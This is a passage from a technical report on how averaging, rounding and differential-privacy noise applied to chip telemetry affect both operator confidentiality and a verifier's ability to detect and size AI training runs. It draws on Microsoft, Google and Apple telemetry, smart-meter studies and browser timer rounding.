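3. The PC runs the one-bit method once for every grid point and stores the resulting bits.
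4. When a request arrives, the PC adds α to its usage. If the sum reaches the next grid point, the PC rounds up to that point, and otherwise it rounds down. It then sends the stored bit for the point it has chosen.

The coarsest grid has only two points, zero and six hours. On this grid, a PC with one hour of use rounds up if its α is at least five hours, which happens with probability 1/6. Over many such PCs, the rounded values average 1/6 × 6 hours, which is the correct one hour. Ding and colleagues prove that this rounding does not reduce accuracy for any grid step, because each PC still sends a 1 with the same probability as in the original formula.

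Suppose the owner's use varies between 50 and 70 minutes from day to day. The rounded value changes only if α falls within one particular 20-minute stretch of the six hours, a chance of about 1 in 18. Otherwise the PC sends the same bit every time.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that, with stored answers, the method no longer satisfies differential privacy over many rounds. When a PC's bit changes, Microsoft knows for certain that the PC's usage changed, though not from what or to what. They prove a weaker guarantee that applies among people with the same pattern, meaning that their rounded usage switches between the same number of values on the same days. If there are w such values, the total ε is w times the ε of one answer. For each of two apps in the month of data, more than 2 million of the 3 million people shared the simplest pattern, in which the rounded value never changes. Between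 1% and 5% had a pattern that at most one other person shared.

To blur when a change happens, each PC also flips its stored bit with a probability of 20% before sending it. With this step, Ding and colleagues give an ε of 0.686 for one round of one app. Their formula yields about 0.57 for these settings, so the published figure is conservative. They give an ε of 1.672 for all of a person's apps together. That total doesn't grow with the number of apps, because nobody can spend more than six hours in apps during a six-hour window.

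The flips make the typical error two-thirds larger, so with a million PCs it is 0.18% of the range instead of 0.11%. Stored answers also limit what Microsoft can gain by asking more often. As long as usage stays the same, each PC sends the same stored bits with the same errors, so averaging over weeks removes only the effect of the flips. Any further improvement requires more devices.

### Google's RAPPOR and Apple's daily allowance

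RAPPOR collects text, such as the address of a user's homepage, and Google used it in Chrome to find malware that changes people's settings. Chrome first converts the address into a row of 128 bits, using two hash functions (fixed rules for scrambling text) to determine which bits to switch on. It then randomises the row once, stores the result, and randomises the stored row again for every report. The stored row limits what anyone can learn about the homepage, however many reports they see, and the second randomisation makes it hard to track a user by their row.

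For Chrome's homepage data, Erlingsson and colleagues give an ε of 0.5343 for one report. By their formula, ε over any number of reports is at most about 2.04 if the homepage stays the same. About 14 million people reported each day, but Google could detect a homepage only if at least roughly 14,000 of them used it. The analysis found 31 unexpected homepages.

RAPPOR's stored answers don't help when a value changes predictably. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of asking people every day for their age in days. Each answer would need a fresh random row, and the rows together would eventually reveal the age. Microsoft's random rounding handles this case because on the coarsest grid a person's bit changes at most once, on a date that depends on the secret α. Chrome has moved at least partly away from RAPPOR. Kochi (2018), in *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code*, deleted the RAPPOR code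 for two web features because Chrome's engineers were using another measurement system, UKM, instead.

Apple announced its system without saying what ε it used. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, took the software apart to find out. They found that each item a Mac sent had an ε of 1 or 2, which is in the usual academic range. But the software also set a daily allowance for each kind of data:

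| Data | Items allowed per day | ε per item | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links into apps | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look-up hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Apple renewed the allowance every day and carried over any unused amount, so a month of full use could reach 480. The actual totals were lower in the versions Tang and colleagues examined. A Mac could use at most 6 a day because links into apps did not yet work there, and an iPhone with iOS 10.1.1 could use 14. The test version of iOS 11 raised the daily limit by at least 29.

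These totals assume that Apple can tell which reports come from the same device. Apple sent no user or device identifiers with the reports, and Tang and colleagues left open how much that reduces the risk. Their main complaint was that Apple kept ε secret. Users who don't know ε cannot judge the protection, and Apple could raise ε in any update without telling anyone, as the test version of iOS 11 showed.

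### Adding the noise later

Because the local model loses accuracy, companies have a reason to add noise later, after many people's data has been combined. The simplest way is to trust the collector. *PETs Use Case* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that promotes privacy practices, describes how Microsoft did this to estimate digital literacy across the United States. From October 2022 to March 2023, a team of Microsoft employees and academics gathered logs of which applications people used on consumer Windows PCs. They gave each PC one score for everyday programs such as browsers and e-mail and another for advanced ones such as developer tools, then averaged the scores by zip code.

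The team added noise only after collection, so the noise protects people from readers of the released dataset but not from Microsoft, which already had the logs. The total ε is 4.1, of which 1.0 went to calculating the weights for the two scores and 3.0 to the zip-code figures. The brief has no explanation for the remaining 0.1. For each histogram, the team used Laplace noise at ε = 0.05. If one PC can change a count by 1, that noise has a standard deviation of 28 PCs, which hardly matters in a zip code with 20,000 machines but is more than half the count in one with 50. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that nobody asked the PCs' owners for informed consent beyond the telemetry terms they had already accepted.

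Secure aggregation removes the need to trust a single collector. Suppose a phone holds the value 40. It splits this into two random-looking numbers that add up to 40, say 913 and −873, and sends one to each of two servers. Neither server can work out the 40 from its number alone. Each server adds up what it receives from all phones, and adding the two sums gives the exact total. Each phone's value stays private as long as the two servers don't share their data. In other versions, the devices agree on random numbers that cancel out in the sum, so one server is enough.

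The exact total can still reveal one person's value, because a collector that knows all the others can subtract them. Some designs therefore have each device add a small share of the noise. With a million devices, each one's noise needs only a thousandth of the final noise's standard deviation, and the result is about as accurate as in the central model. A dishonest collector can undermine this protection by inventing devices, which is known as a Sybil attack. If 999,999 of the million are fakes that add no noise, the collector can subtract their values and read the real one almost exactly.

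Recent systems add the noise inside trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that encrypt their memory, stop even the server's owner from reading or altering the program inside, and produce a signed proof of which program is running. Cheu and colleagues describe how Google uses them:

1. The phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it, with their privacy settings.
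2. A key service, which itself runs in a protected area, gives the decryption key only to programs on that list.
3. Those programs add up the data, add the noise and release only the noisy result.

Google publishes the programs' source code and records each version in a public log, so outsiders can check that the servers apply the promised ε. The results are as accurate as in the central model, but users don't have to trust Google. They still have to trust the processor's manufacturer, which the design assumes does not collude with Google.

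Fake uploads remain possible, and Cheu and colleagues show how they could expose one person. Their system sets the ceiling on each person's contribution from the data, at about the 83rd percentile. If it did this without noise, an attacker could mix one person's upload with 82 fakes that each contribute to one category and 17 that each contribute to two, and the ceiling would equal that person's number of categories. Google also adds noise to this step to prevent that. The system does not yet protect against side channels, such as the length of the encrypted data or a program's running time, which are similar to the leaks from GPU power readings.

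Google and Meta already use this approach in production. Meta's analytics system runs on Intel's version of the hardware, and Meta makes the code available for audit before devices send any data, according to *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024). Google uses the approach in Recorder, a voice-memo app on its Pixel phones, where a small language model inside the protected area sorts transcripts into topics. Tandon, in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, reports an ε of 1 per user for finding the topic labels and says the production system runs only on ordinary processors, in batches of up to about 100,000 inputs.

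Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, uses the approach to find words missing from its dictionary (*How to DP-fy Your Data*, 2025). Google now also trains Gboard's language models this way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models train faster and are more accurate at a smaller ε than with the previous system, and that outsiders can verify that ε.

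### Three conditions

All these systems rely on large numbers of independent devices. The one-bit method needs them for accuracy, and the noise a trusted collector adds is small only relative to a large total. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that the privacy guarantee also weakens when one person reports through several devices or one device reports closely related facts, because the collector can combine the reports. If 1,000 devices all held the same value, the one-bit method at ε = 1 would reveal it to within about 3% of the range, even though each device met its own guarantee. The chips in a training cluster are close to this case because they all work on one job for one owner.

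The collector must also be asking about a population. Microsoft wants to know how much people use an app, and Google wants to know which homepages malware installs, and neither answer depends on any one person. According to Microsoft Research, the collector can see general trends while learning almost nothing about any specific user. Someone verifying the scale of AI training, however, is asking about one particular operator, and it is not obvious whether the noise should hide the data from one chip, one hour or the whole company.

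Finally, the people who control the devices must have no reason to lie. Randomised response works only if they follow the rules of the coin flips, and nobody can check a single answer, because every answer is consistent with every true value. Tang and colleagues found that Apple's software has some protection against tampering. It holds back any data with an ε above 2, although someone with administrator rights could still raise the daily allowance. This protects users' privacy more than the accuracy of Apple's statistics, but Apple had little reason to worry about false reports. The owner of a PC gains nothing by misreporting how long a spreadsheet was open, whereas the operator of a training run that ended just short of a legal threshold might gain a great deal by misreporting its size.

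## What does averaging readings over time hide?

A single operator can average its own readings over time and keep the total exact, whereas Microsoft's and Google's noise cancels out only over thousands of independent devices. Averaging the twelve invented power readings removed the four-second rhythm completely, but this was partly luck, because exactly three cycles fitted into twelve seconds. In general, how much of a pattern remains depends on how long it lasts compared with the averaging interval.

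### Training steps in a one-minute average

Suppose each training step takes ten seconds, and power falls by 290 watts during the last 2.5 seconds, while the chips exchange results. A 64-second average covers six whole steps and four more seconds. The six steps contribute the same amount to every average, so averages differ only in how much of a dip falls in the other four seconds. Those four seconds can contain a whole dip or none, so the averages vary by at most 290 × 2.5 ÷ 64, or about 11 watts, which is 4% of the original swing.

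A smooth wave follows a simple formula, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use to describe a power meter that reports averages:

share of the wave that survives = |sin(π × interval ÷ period)| ÷ (π × interval ÷ period).

With a 10-second period and a 64-second interval, averaging leaves 0.95 ÷ 20.1, or 4.7%, of the wave's amplitude. A 60-second interval would leave nothing, because exactly six cycles fit into it, but an operator can't rely on that because real training steps vary in length. The sine is never larger than 1, so the fraction left is at most period ÷ (π × interval). A dip with sharp edges is a sum of many waves, and averaging shrinks the faster ones more.

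| Averaging interval | 1-second steps | 4-second steps | 10-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 2.1% | 8.5% | 21% |
| 64 seconds | 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 minutes | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 1 hour | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.09% |

The figures are upper bounds on the share of the ripple that survives averaging. As the example cluster showed, a rival who knows how long a step takes can calculate the model's parameter count multiplied by its tokens per step. One-minute averages remove most of the evidence of step length.

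Averaging across chips at the same moment would not hide the dips in power, because the chips in a training run exchange results together and so dip together. If all 50,000 chips in the example drop by 290 watts every four seconds, the site's power draw falls by 14.5 megawatts each time, and the mean over all chips dips as far as a single chip's reading. Kimpson and colleagues expect the ripple from N synchronised chips to grow in proportion to N, whereas fluctuations that differ from chip to chip grow only in proportion to √N. Adding up the whole cluster therefore makes the training rhythm easier to find.

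### Pauses that survive an hourly average

A pause longer than the averaging interval comes through at full depth. A shorter one shrinks in proportion:

fall in the average = fall in power × length of the pause ÷ interval.

Each chip in the example cluster draws 620 watts on average while training, 300 while the cluster saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model on disk, from which training can resume after a failure), and 120 while the run restarts or the chips sit idle. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

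| Event | Fall in a one-minute average | Fall in an hourly average | Fall in a daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, 2 minutes | 320 W | 11 W | 0.4 W |
| Restart, 20 minutes | 500 W | 167 W | 7 W |
| Idle period, 6 hours | 500 W | 500 W | 125 W |

The restart is easy to spot in an hourly record because it lowers that hour's average by more than a quarter. A single checkpoint might disappear among ordinary fluctuations, but if the operator saves the model every three hours, every third average is slightly lower, and that pattern would stand out over the 1,584 hours of the run.

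Slowdowns also remain visible after averaging. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which overheating GPUs, overloaded server processors and congested network links cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Each training step finishes only when the slowest chip does, so a single fault of this kind can slow the whole run.

A rival can therefore learn more about efficiency from an hourly record than from an exact total. The total is enough to work out that the example cluster averaged 35% utilisation. If the hourly record also shows that the cluster lost 6% of its time to restarts, the rival can work out that it ran at about 37% the rest of the time, and can judge the operator's software separately from its maintenance. Averaging over the whole 66 days hides the restarts but not the 35% average.

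### Reading less often

An operator could also send fewer readings without averaging them, for example one power reading every four seconds. This doesn't preserve the total, as averaging does, and it can make a fast pattern look like a slow one.

In the twelve invented readings, power drops every fourth second. An operator that sends only the readings from seconds 1, 5 and 9 reports 690, 695 and 700 watts and misses every dip. Multiplying their mean by twelve gives 8,340, which is 12% above the true sum of 7,440. The readings from seconds 4, 8 and 12 all fall in dips, and the same calculation gives 4,860, which is 35% too low. Over a long run, taking readings at random moments would avoid this error.

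Reading every three seconds would show the recipient a twelve-second rhythm that does not exist. Seconds 3, 6, 9 and 12 give 680, 705, 700 and 400 watts, and the next reading to catch a dip comes at second 24. Engineers call this effect aliasing. A series of readings can represent a pattern faithfully only if it includes more than two readings per cycle, and any pattern too fast for that appears as a slower one.

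Ordinary telemetry counters can also fold fast patterns into slower ones. If a training run takes 0.9 steps a second, NVML's one-second average shrinks the resulting ripple in power to 11% of its size. When readings are taken one second apart, the remaining ripple appears to repeat every ten seconds. A rival who mistook ten seconds for the step length would overestimate the product of parameters and tokens per step ninefold.

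Averaging readings before sending them greatly reduces aliasing but does not eliminate it. In a series of 64-second averages, the 4.7% left over from a ten-second step appears as a weak wave with a period of 160 seconds. Steps of 9.7 or 11.4 seconds would produce the same wave, so the recipient could not tell which step length caused it. A second series at a different interval would narrow the possibilities, so an operator that relies on averaging should always use the same interval.

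The wave might be small enough to miss, although a perfectly steady one would eventually emerge from the noise over the 89,100 such averages in a 66-day run. In practice the step length drifts. Kimpson and colleagues cite a finding that temperature alone shifts throughput by 1–2% over a day. If steps became 1% longer, the apparent period would move from 160 to about 190 seconds, and this drift makes the wave much harder to detect.

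### How fast a detector needs its readings

Blurring also affects the search for training hidden on chips that supposedly serve customers. Three recent studies measured how well a detector can find such training. They describe their data by sampling rate, averaging interval and observation window, which are easy to confuse.

Rahman and Tajdari varied the observation window, which is the stretch of readings that the classifier judges at once. The classifier reached 98.15% accuracy on five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% on every window from 15 seconds to two minutes. This didn't test the effect of averaging, because they kept the rate at one reading a second. A two-minute window contained 120 readings of each counter, and a two-minute average would reduce them to one. They list other sampling rates as future work.

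Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses 166 quantities calculated from each window of readings. Some are levels, such as mean power and maximum memory, and others describe how the readings change from second to second, such as whether power repeats itself after 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds. In the version they propose for real use, the first stage separates AI work from everything else and relies heavily on levels. The second stage separates training from inference and ignores levels, partly because an operator could imitate them. This suggests that one-minute averages would keep most of what the first stage needs but remove most of what the second needs.

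Rahman and Tajdari also ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and measured how many operations each performed per byte moved to or from memory. For 101 of them, or 35%, this ratio fell within the range typical of training. They conclude that a detector has to look at how the readings change over time. However, the ratio is not one of NVML's counters, so the experiment does not settle how well nine hourly averages would detect training.

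In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp varied the sampling rate. They clamped a magnetic probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at about ten million samples a second. The traces covered 17 language models, in training and in inference, and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with an accuracy of 0.966, compared with 0.548 for always choosing the most common class. Accuracy was still 0.946 when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, though it was lower, at 0.921, when they cut the rate 128-fold.

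This result doesn't show that slow telemetry would work, because the lowest rate they tried was still 38,000 samples a second. The probe also can't detect changes slower than 34 cycles a second, so it measures only the fast fluctuations that NVML averages away. Training was recognizable mainly by the moment when the chip updates the model's parameters, which is quieter than the rest of the step.

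Kimpson and colleagues tested rates much closer to those of ordinary telemetry, for a power meter at the entrance to a whole data centre. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one. In their simulation, training takes between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, and power falls by about 30% while the chips exchange results. Their detector works in four steps:

1. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
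2. It calculates how strong each rhythm is in each piece.
3. It looks for a strong rhythm that changes only slowly from one piece to the next.
4. It raises an alarm if that rhythm is stronger than a threshold, which the researchers set so that 1% of traces without a large training run trigger it.

With 20 readings a second, each averaged over half a second, the detector caught 94% of training runs, but with one-second averages it caught only 32%. A one-second average completely removes a rhythm of one step a second, which is in the middle of the simulated range. Taking fewer readings had a similar effect. The detector caught nearly every run at 2, 5, 10 or 20 readings a second, but only 33% at one reading a second, and it did no better than chance at one every two seconds.

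Aliasing explains most of the loss at one reading a second. Rhythms between 0.7 and 1.3 steps a second, which make up 60% of the range, appear as rhythms below 0.3 cycles a second, outside the band the detector searches. Watching those runs for longer would help only if the verifier also searched for slower rhythms, which would require the detector to use pieces longer than 16 seconds.

| Study | Data | Rates tested | Result |
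|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine NVML counters per chip, on real GPUs | One reading a second | 98.15% accuracy on 5-second windows, 98.21% on 30-second windows |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables of one real GPU | 9.8 million to 38,000 readings a second | Accuracy falls from 0.966 to 0.946 |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole data centre | 20 readings a second to one every two seconds | Nearly all runs caught at two or more a second, 33% at one, chance below that |

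Rahman and Tajdari's detector works at a rate where the facility meter mostly fails. It reads nine counters for every chip, including memory, whereas the meter gives one figure for the entire site. Rahman and Tajdari also ran small, real jobs on at most eight GPUs, while Kimpson and colleagues simulated a large synchronised run and had to invent their own model of inference power. Their method has another weakness, which is that it detects a regular schedule rather than training itself. In a further test, they gave several classifiers other periodic loads, such as inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and the classifiers labelled at least 97% of those traces as training.

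The critical interval probably grows with step length. In the simulation, detection held when the average covered half of a typical step and collapsed when it covered a whole one. If that ratio holds for the example cluster, a verifier could still detect its four-second steps from two-second averages but not from four-second ones. None of the three studies tested an interval longer than two seconds, so they offer no direct evidence about the one-minute or hourly averages that an operator might prefer.

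### What household electricity meters show

Researchers have tested much longer intervals on smart meters, which report a household's electricity use every few minutes or seconds. An outsider may be able to tell from these readings which appliances are running. The usual method, edge detection, looks for the jump in power when an appliance switches on. Eibl and Engel (2015) studied how longer intervals affect edge detection in *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*. The method detects appliances less accurately as the interval grows, according to Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) in *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*.

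Averaging protects much less against a classifier that looks at a whole day of readings. In *Enhancing User Privacy by Preprocessing Distributed Smart Meter Data*, Reinhardt, Englert and Christin (2013) used 1,555 day-long recordings of single appliances, covering 119 devices of 35 types, with one reading a second. Their classifier identified the appliance type correctly 90.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 73.8% when they kept only one reading every 400 seconds. Averaging the readings over each interval instead gave slightly less privacy.

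Appliances can still be recognisable from 400-second averages. In earlier work, Reinhardt and colleagues found that an appliance's maximum and average power were the most useful features for recognising it. Averaging over 400 seconds preserves the average power, which a single reading every 400 seconds can easily miss. A day also contains 216 such averages, enough to trace the cycle of a dishwasher that runs for hours.

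Radovanovic and colleagues tested longer intervals, up to a full week. They used a year of 15-minute readings from 1,208 Austrian households and tried to predict eight facts about each home from one week of data, such as whether it had a swimming pool. They scored the predictions from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. For three of the eight facts, including whether the home was larger than 100 square metres, the score fell from about 0.65 with 15-minute readings to about 0.36 with the coarsest data, a single figure for the week's total consumption. That total still helped to separate large homes from small ones. Recognising a swimming pool depended much more on the pattern within the day.

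Scores also fell unevenly as the averaging interval grew. They hardly changed between 15 minutes and one hour, or between one day and seven days. Most of the loss occurred between one hour and one day, where averaging erases the daily routine. Lengthening the interval seems to add protection mainly when it becomes longer than some revealing pattern.

Averaging hides some of the information in chip readings and preserves the rest. The training rhythm, like the swimming pool, disappears once the interval is long enough. Memory in use, like the size of the home, barely changes during a run, so its hourly average is as informative as any single reading. Steady power levels also survive, and in the Energon experiments they differed between small models. The comparison with homes is limited, because Radovanovic and colleagues had more than a thousand labelled households to learn from, and no outsider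 has a thousand labelled frontier training runs.

### An interval that hides the model but shows training

No averaging interval seems to hide the length of a training step while preserving the rhythm that some detectors look for. Kimpson and colleagues' detector works by locating that rhythm, so any data good enough for it also contains the step length, the clue to architecture that averaging was supposed to remove. Much longer averages remove both the clue and the detector's signal.

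Some signs of training might survive an hourly average. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study of Microsoft's data centres in which training drew more power than inference, and hourly averaging would preserve that difference. Training also tends to run day and night, while customer demand for inference probably varies with the time of day. An operator can blur both signs for innocent reasons, for instance by running large batches of inference in quiet hours.

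A stronger sign of training might be that all the chips stop together. When one part fails in a synchronised run, thousands of chips go idle in the same hour, whereas servers that answer separate customers can usually fail one at a time. A verifier with hourly averages for each chip could look for these shared drops. But the drops come from restarts and stalls, which also reveal how efficiently the operator runs its cluster. Short averaging intervals may therefore expose the model's architecture and long ones the operator's efficiency, and in both cases the verifier could detect training only from information the operator would like to hide.

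The conflict is milder on chips that the operator openly uses for training, because the verifier only needs to add up the total there, and averages preserve the total at any interval. It is sharper on chips that supposedly serve customers, where the verifier needs detailed readings to rule out hidden training.

None of the three detection studies tried to infer a model's design from the readings. Energon did, but it used unaveraged readings and only inference workloads. A fairly simple experiment could test how averaging affects both tasks. It would record many models in training and in inference, average the readings over intervals from a few seconds to a day, and measure at each interval how well one classifier detects training and another recovers the number of layers. Rahman and Tajdari's recordings would be a natural starting point, but they contain 1,404 runs in about 65 hours, or less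 than three minutes per run on average. Testing hourly averages would require runs that last for days, on enough chips for restarts and stalls to occur as they do in a large cluster.

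## What does rounding readings into bins hide?

Averaging blurs readings across time, which shrinks fast patterns but preserves steady levels. Binning blurs the size of each reading, so the changes it hides depend on where the bin edges fall. With the 250-watt bins used earlier, a chip whose power falls from 740 to 510 watts every four seconds would always report the same bin, which would hide its training rhythm. A chip whose power moves between 745 and 755 watts would jump back and forth between two bins.

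Binning works best on readings that hardly change, which averaging does not hide. Memory in use is the clearest example. With bins 16 gigabytes wide, an 80-gigabyte chip with 70 gigabytes in use would report "64 to 80" for the whole run, and the recipient could not narrow that range by collecting more readings.

### Equal widths and doubling widths

Equal-width bins of 10²⁵ operations would place the example run between 9 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and its utilisation between 31.6% and 35.1%. They would reveal very little about the size of a run of 10²⁴ operations, but they would give the size of a run of 10²⁷, and its operator's utilisation, to within 1%.

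Each factor-of-two bin is twice as wide as the one below it, so the uncertainty is the same proportion of the total for every run. With edges at 5 × 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶, the verifier would learn that the example cluster's utilisation was between 17.5% and 35.1%. Fourteen such bins cover the range from 10²³ to 10²⁷ operations.

Bin edges have to fall on the legal thresholds. If a bin ran from 8 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶, the verifier could not tell whether the run had crossed 10²⁶. Edges that double each time cannot fall on both the European threshold of 10²⁵ and the Californian one of 10²⁶, because the two are a factor of ten apart. Edges at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times 10²⁵ would fit both.

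### Why rounding has no ε

Rounding alone does not provide differential privacy, which limits how much one unit of data can change the probability of any output. Suppose the unit is one chip-hour, which can add up to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the total without it is 10¹⁸ operations below a bin edge. Adding a chip-hour at that maximum changes the probability that the operator reports the upper bin from 0 to 1, which no finite ε allows. Microsoft's one-bit method also rounds, but its privacy guarantee comes from the random bit that each PC sends.

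Such a close call is rare. With bins 10²⁴ wide, a total lands within one chip-hour of the next edge about once in 280,000 cases. But fluctuating readings often cross edges, and the crossings help reveal the average. Suppose a chip's power varies around 740 watts with a standard deviation of 20 watts. About 31% of its readings then exceed 750 and fall into the upper bin. A recipient who knows the size of the fluctuations can infer from the 31% that the average lies half a standard deviation below the edge, at 740 watts. If the fluctuations were independent from one second to the next, an hour of readings would give the average to within about half a watt, despite bins 250 watts wide. Real fluctuations last longer than a second, so reaching that precision would take more time.

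If a chip's power reading is perfectly steady, averaging many binned readings reveals no more than a single one does. *PhotoFinish* (2026), a paper on timing attacks, makes the general point that averaging cannot recover a difference that always rounds to the same value, and helps only when noise makes the readings vary. A little natural noise in a chip's power therefore makes binning less protective.

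### A running total that ticks

A running total crosses every bin edge as it grows. Suppose the operator of the example cluster reports its total operations so far, rounded down to a multiple of 10²⁴. The cluster performs 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the reported figure goes up by one step every 57,143 seconds, or 15.9 hours. The verifier knows the exact total at the moment of each step, but only to within 10²⁴ between steps.

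The run ends after 99 steps, the last of them 1,571 hours after the start. A verifier who knows the start and the last step to within an hour can calculate

99 × 10²⁴ operations ÷ (50,000 chips × 1,571 hours) ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour,

which is 35% of the chip's peak. The uncertainty of one hour in 1,571 is less than 0.1%, so the verifier has the operator's utilisation almost exactly.

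The gaps between steps also show how the rate changed. The six-hour idle period from the earlier example would stretch one gap from 15.9 to 21.9 hours. The one-hour uncertainty would hide a 20-minute restart.

Wider steps barely help, because the verifier only needs one exact total at one known time.

| Size of step | Time between steps | Steps in the run | What the verifier learns about average utilisation |
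|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 15.9 hours | 99 | 35%, to within 0.06% of its value |
| 10²⁵ | 6.6 days | 9 | 35%, to within 0.07% of its value |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 33 days | 1 | 35%, to within 0.13% of its value |
| 10²⁶ | – | 0 | Below 35.1% |

### How researchers sharpened rounded clocks

Browser makers ran into the same problem when they rounded their clocks. Web pages can run programs that time operations, and tiny differences in timing can reveal what else the computer is doing. In late 2015, Chrome and Firefox began giving pages a clock rounded to 5 microseconds. Tor Browser, which people use for anonymity, rounded its clock to 100 milliseconds.

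Kohlbrenner and Shacham (2016), in *Trusted Browsers for Uncertain Times*, showed that a page could recover time about a hundred times finer than the clock displayed. Their method has four steps:

1. The page runs a simple counting loop and measures how many passes fit between two ticks of the rounded clock.
2. It waits for a tick and then starts the operation it wants to time.
3. When the operation ends, it counts the loop passes that remain until the next tick.
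4. The missing passes show what fraction of the tick the operation took.

On a clock rounded to 100 milliseconds, about 1.93 million passes fitted into one tick. If 1.87 million remain after the operation, it took about 3% of the tick, or 3 milliseconds. Kohlbrenner and Shacham averaged 100 runs for each setting and compared the results with an unrounded clock:

| Clock rounded to | Measured time of a 0.298 ms operation | Measured time of a 3.033 ms operation |
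|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.296 ms | 3.010 ms |
| 10 ms | 0.332 ms | 3.159 ms |
| 100 ms | 0.560 ms | 3.330 ms |
| 500 ms | 1.294 ms | 3.437 ms |

In *Fantastic Timers and Where to Find Them*, Schwarz, Maurice and colleagues recovered a resolution of 15 microseconds from a clock rounded to 100 milliseconds. An attacker in a browser chooses when the operation starts. A verifier of a training run can't, but doesn't need to, because a running total rises steadily and reaches each bin edge by itself. The verifier can time these crossings with an ordinary clock instead of a counting loop.

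Browser makers responded by making the rounding coarser and less regular. Chrome 91 moved from 5 to 100 microseconds on desktop computers, except for pages that isolate themselves from other sites. Geoff (2021), a developer of Apple's browser engine, WebKit, objected that 100 microseconds was still much too fine for vulnerable pages. W3C's *High Resolution Time* (2026), the current draft standard, keeps 100 microseconds as a minimum, lets browsers add random variation ("jitter"), and calls clock resolution an unsolved area of research. *Deterministic Browser* (2017) argues that jitter only slows timing attacks. Attackers also enlarge the timing difference they want to measure by repeating the operation, and *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) reports doing this reliably enough to defeat coarse clocks in a production cloud.

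Kohlbrenner and Shacham designed a browser that limits the leak without stopping it completely. It updates its clock at random intervals and delays other events in the same way, to cap the rate at which any program can extract information. They expected a cap of about 50 bits a second in general use. An attacker in a browser often wants thousands of bits, such as a long list of visited websites, but a training cluster's average utilisation is a single number, and seven bits are enough to give it to within one percentage point.

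### Coarser dates, random offsets and single reports

An operator can blur the time of each step as well as the total. Reporting once a week would do this, but only if the steps are also wide. With steps of 10²⁴, the ninth weekly report would read 95 × 10²⁴, which alone would narrow utilisation to between 34.9% and 35.3%. With steps of 10²⁵, all nine reports together would narrow it only to between 33.1% and 36.7%, if the rate is steady. A last report on day 66 would lower the upper limit to 35.1%.

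Adding a random offset to the total before rounding would do little to hide the rate. If the operator drew one secret number between 0 and 10²⁴, as each PC does with α in Microsoft's method, the verifier could no longer predict the first step from the start of the run. But the later steps would still come every 15.9 hours, and the gaps between them would reveal the rate. If the operator instead drew a new offset for every step, the gaps would vary between almost nothing and 31.7 hours. A straight line fitted through all 99 steps would still give the rate to about 0.1%, because the random shifts cancel out.

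Microsoft's offset works because a PC's usage tends to stay near the same value, whereas a running total only rises. An offset can protect a rising total if the total crosses an edge no more than once. With a rounding step of 10²⁶ and a secret offset of up to 10²⁶, the example run would almost certainly make the reported total jump once, on a random date. But a run half as large would cause a jump half the time, so the verifier could no longer tell from a jump whether a run had crossed the threshold.

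The simplest remedy is to report only once, at the end of the run, so there are no steps to time. With the coin-like bins, the verifier would learn only that the total was between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ and that utilisation was between 17.5% and 35.1%. But the verifier would learn nothing until the run was over, which may be too late if crossing a threshold triggers safety tests during training.

Even if the operator reports only once per run, a recipient can combine reports from several runs to estimate utilisation more precisely. Suppose the operator next trains a model for 75 days on the same chips at the same 35% utilisation. The total is 1.13 × 10²⁶, so the operator reports the bin from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶, which implies a utilisation of at least 30.9%. A recipient who assumes that utilisation has not changed can now narrow it to between 30.9% and 35.1%, a range less than a quarter as wide as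 after the first report.

### What Google and Microsoft blurred in their cluster logs

Cloud companies have published logs of their data centres for researchers while trying to keep commercial secrets out of them. *Obfuscatory obscanturism* (Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein, 2012) explains how Google prepared 29 days of records from a cluster of about 11,000 computers when it did not want to reveal the size of its fleet, its exact hardware or its performance. The paper cites a sorting benchmark for which Google had published a time of 68 seconds. Within a year, engineers at Yahoo had roughly matched it. An operator that hides its utilisation has the same worry about competitors.

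Google hashed names, divided every measurement of computing capacity by the largest machine's capacity, and limited the precision of the results. Reiss and colleagues expected that this would not hide actual processor use. Many programs keep exactly one processor core fully busy, so a histogram of processor use has a spike at one core, and a reader who finds the spike can undo the scaling. In their test, the spike was still visible with bins a fifth of a core wide.

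Chip telemetry probably has similar spikes. A chip running at its power limit draws the wattage listed on its data sheet. If an operator multiplied all power readings by a secret factor, a spike at the limit would reveal the factor.

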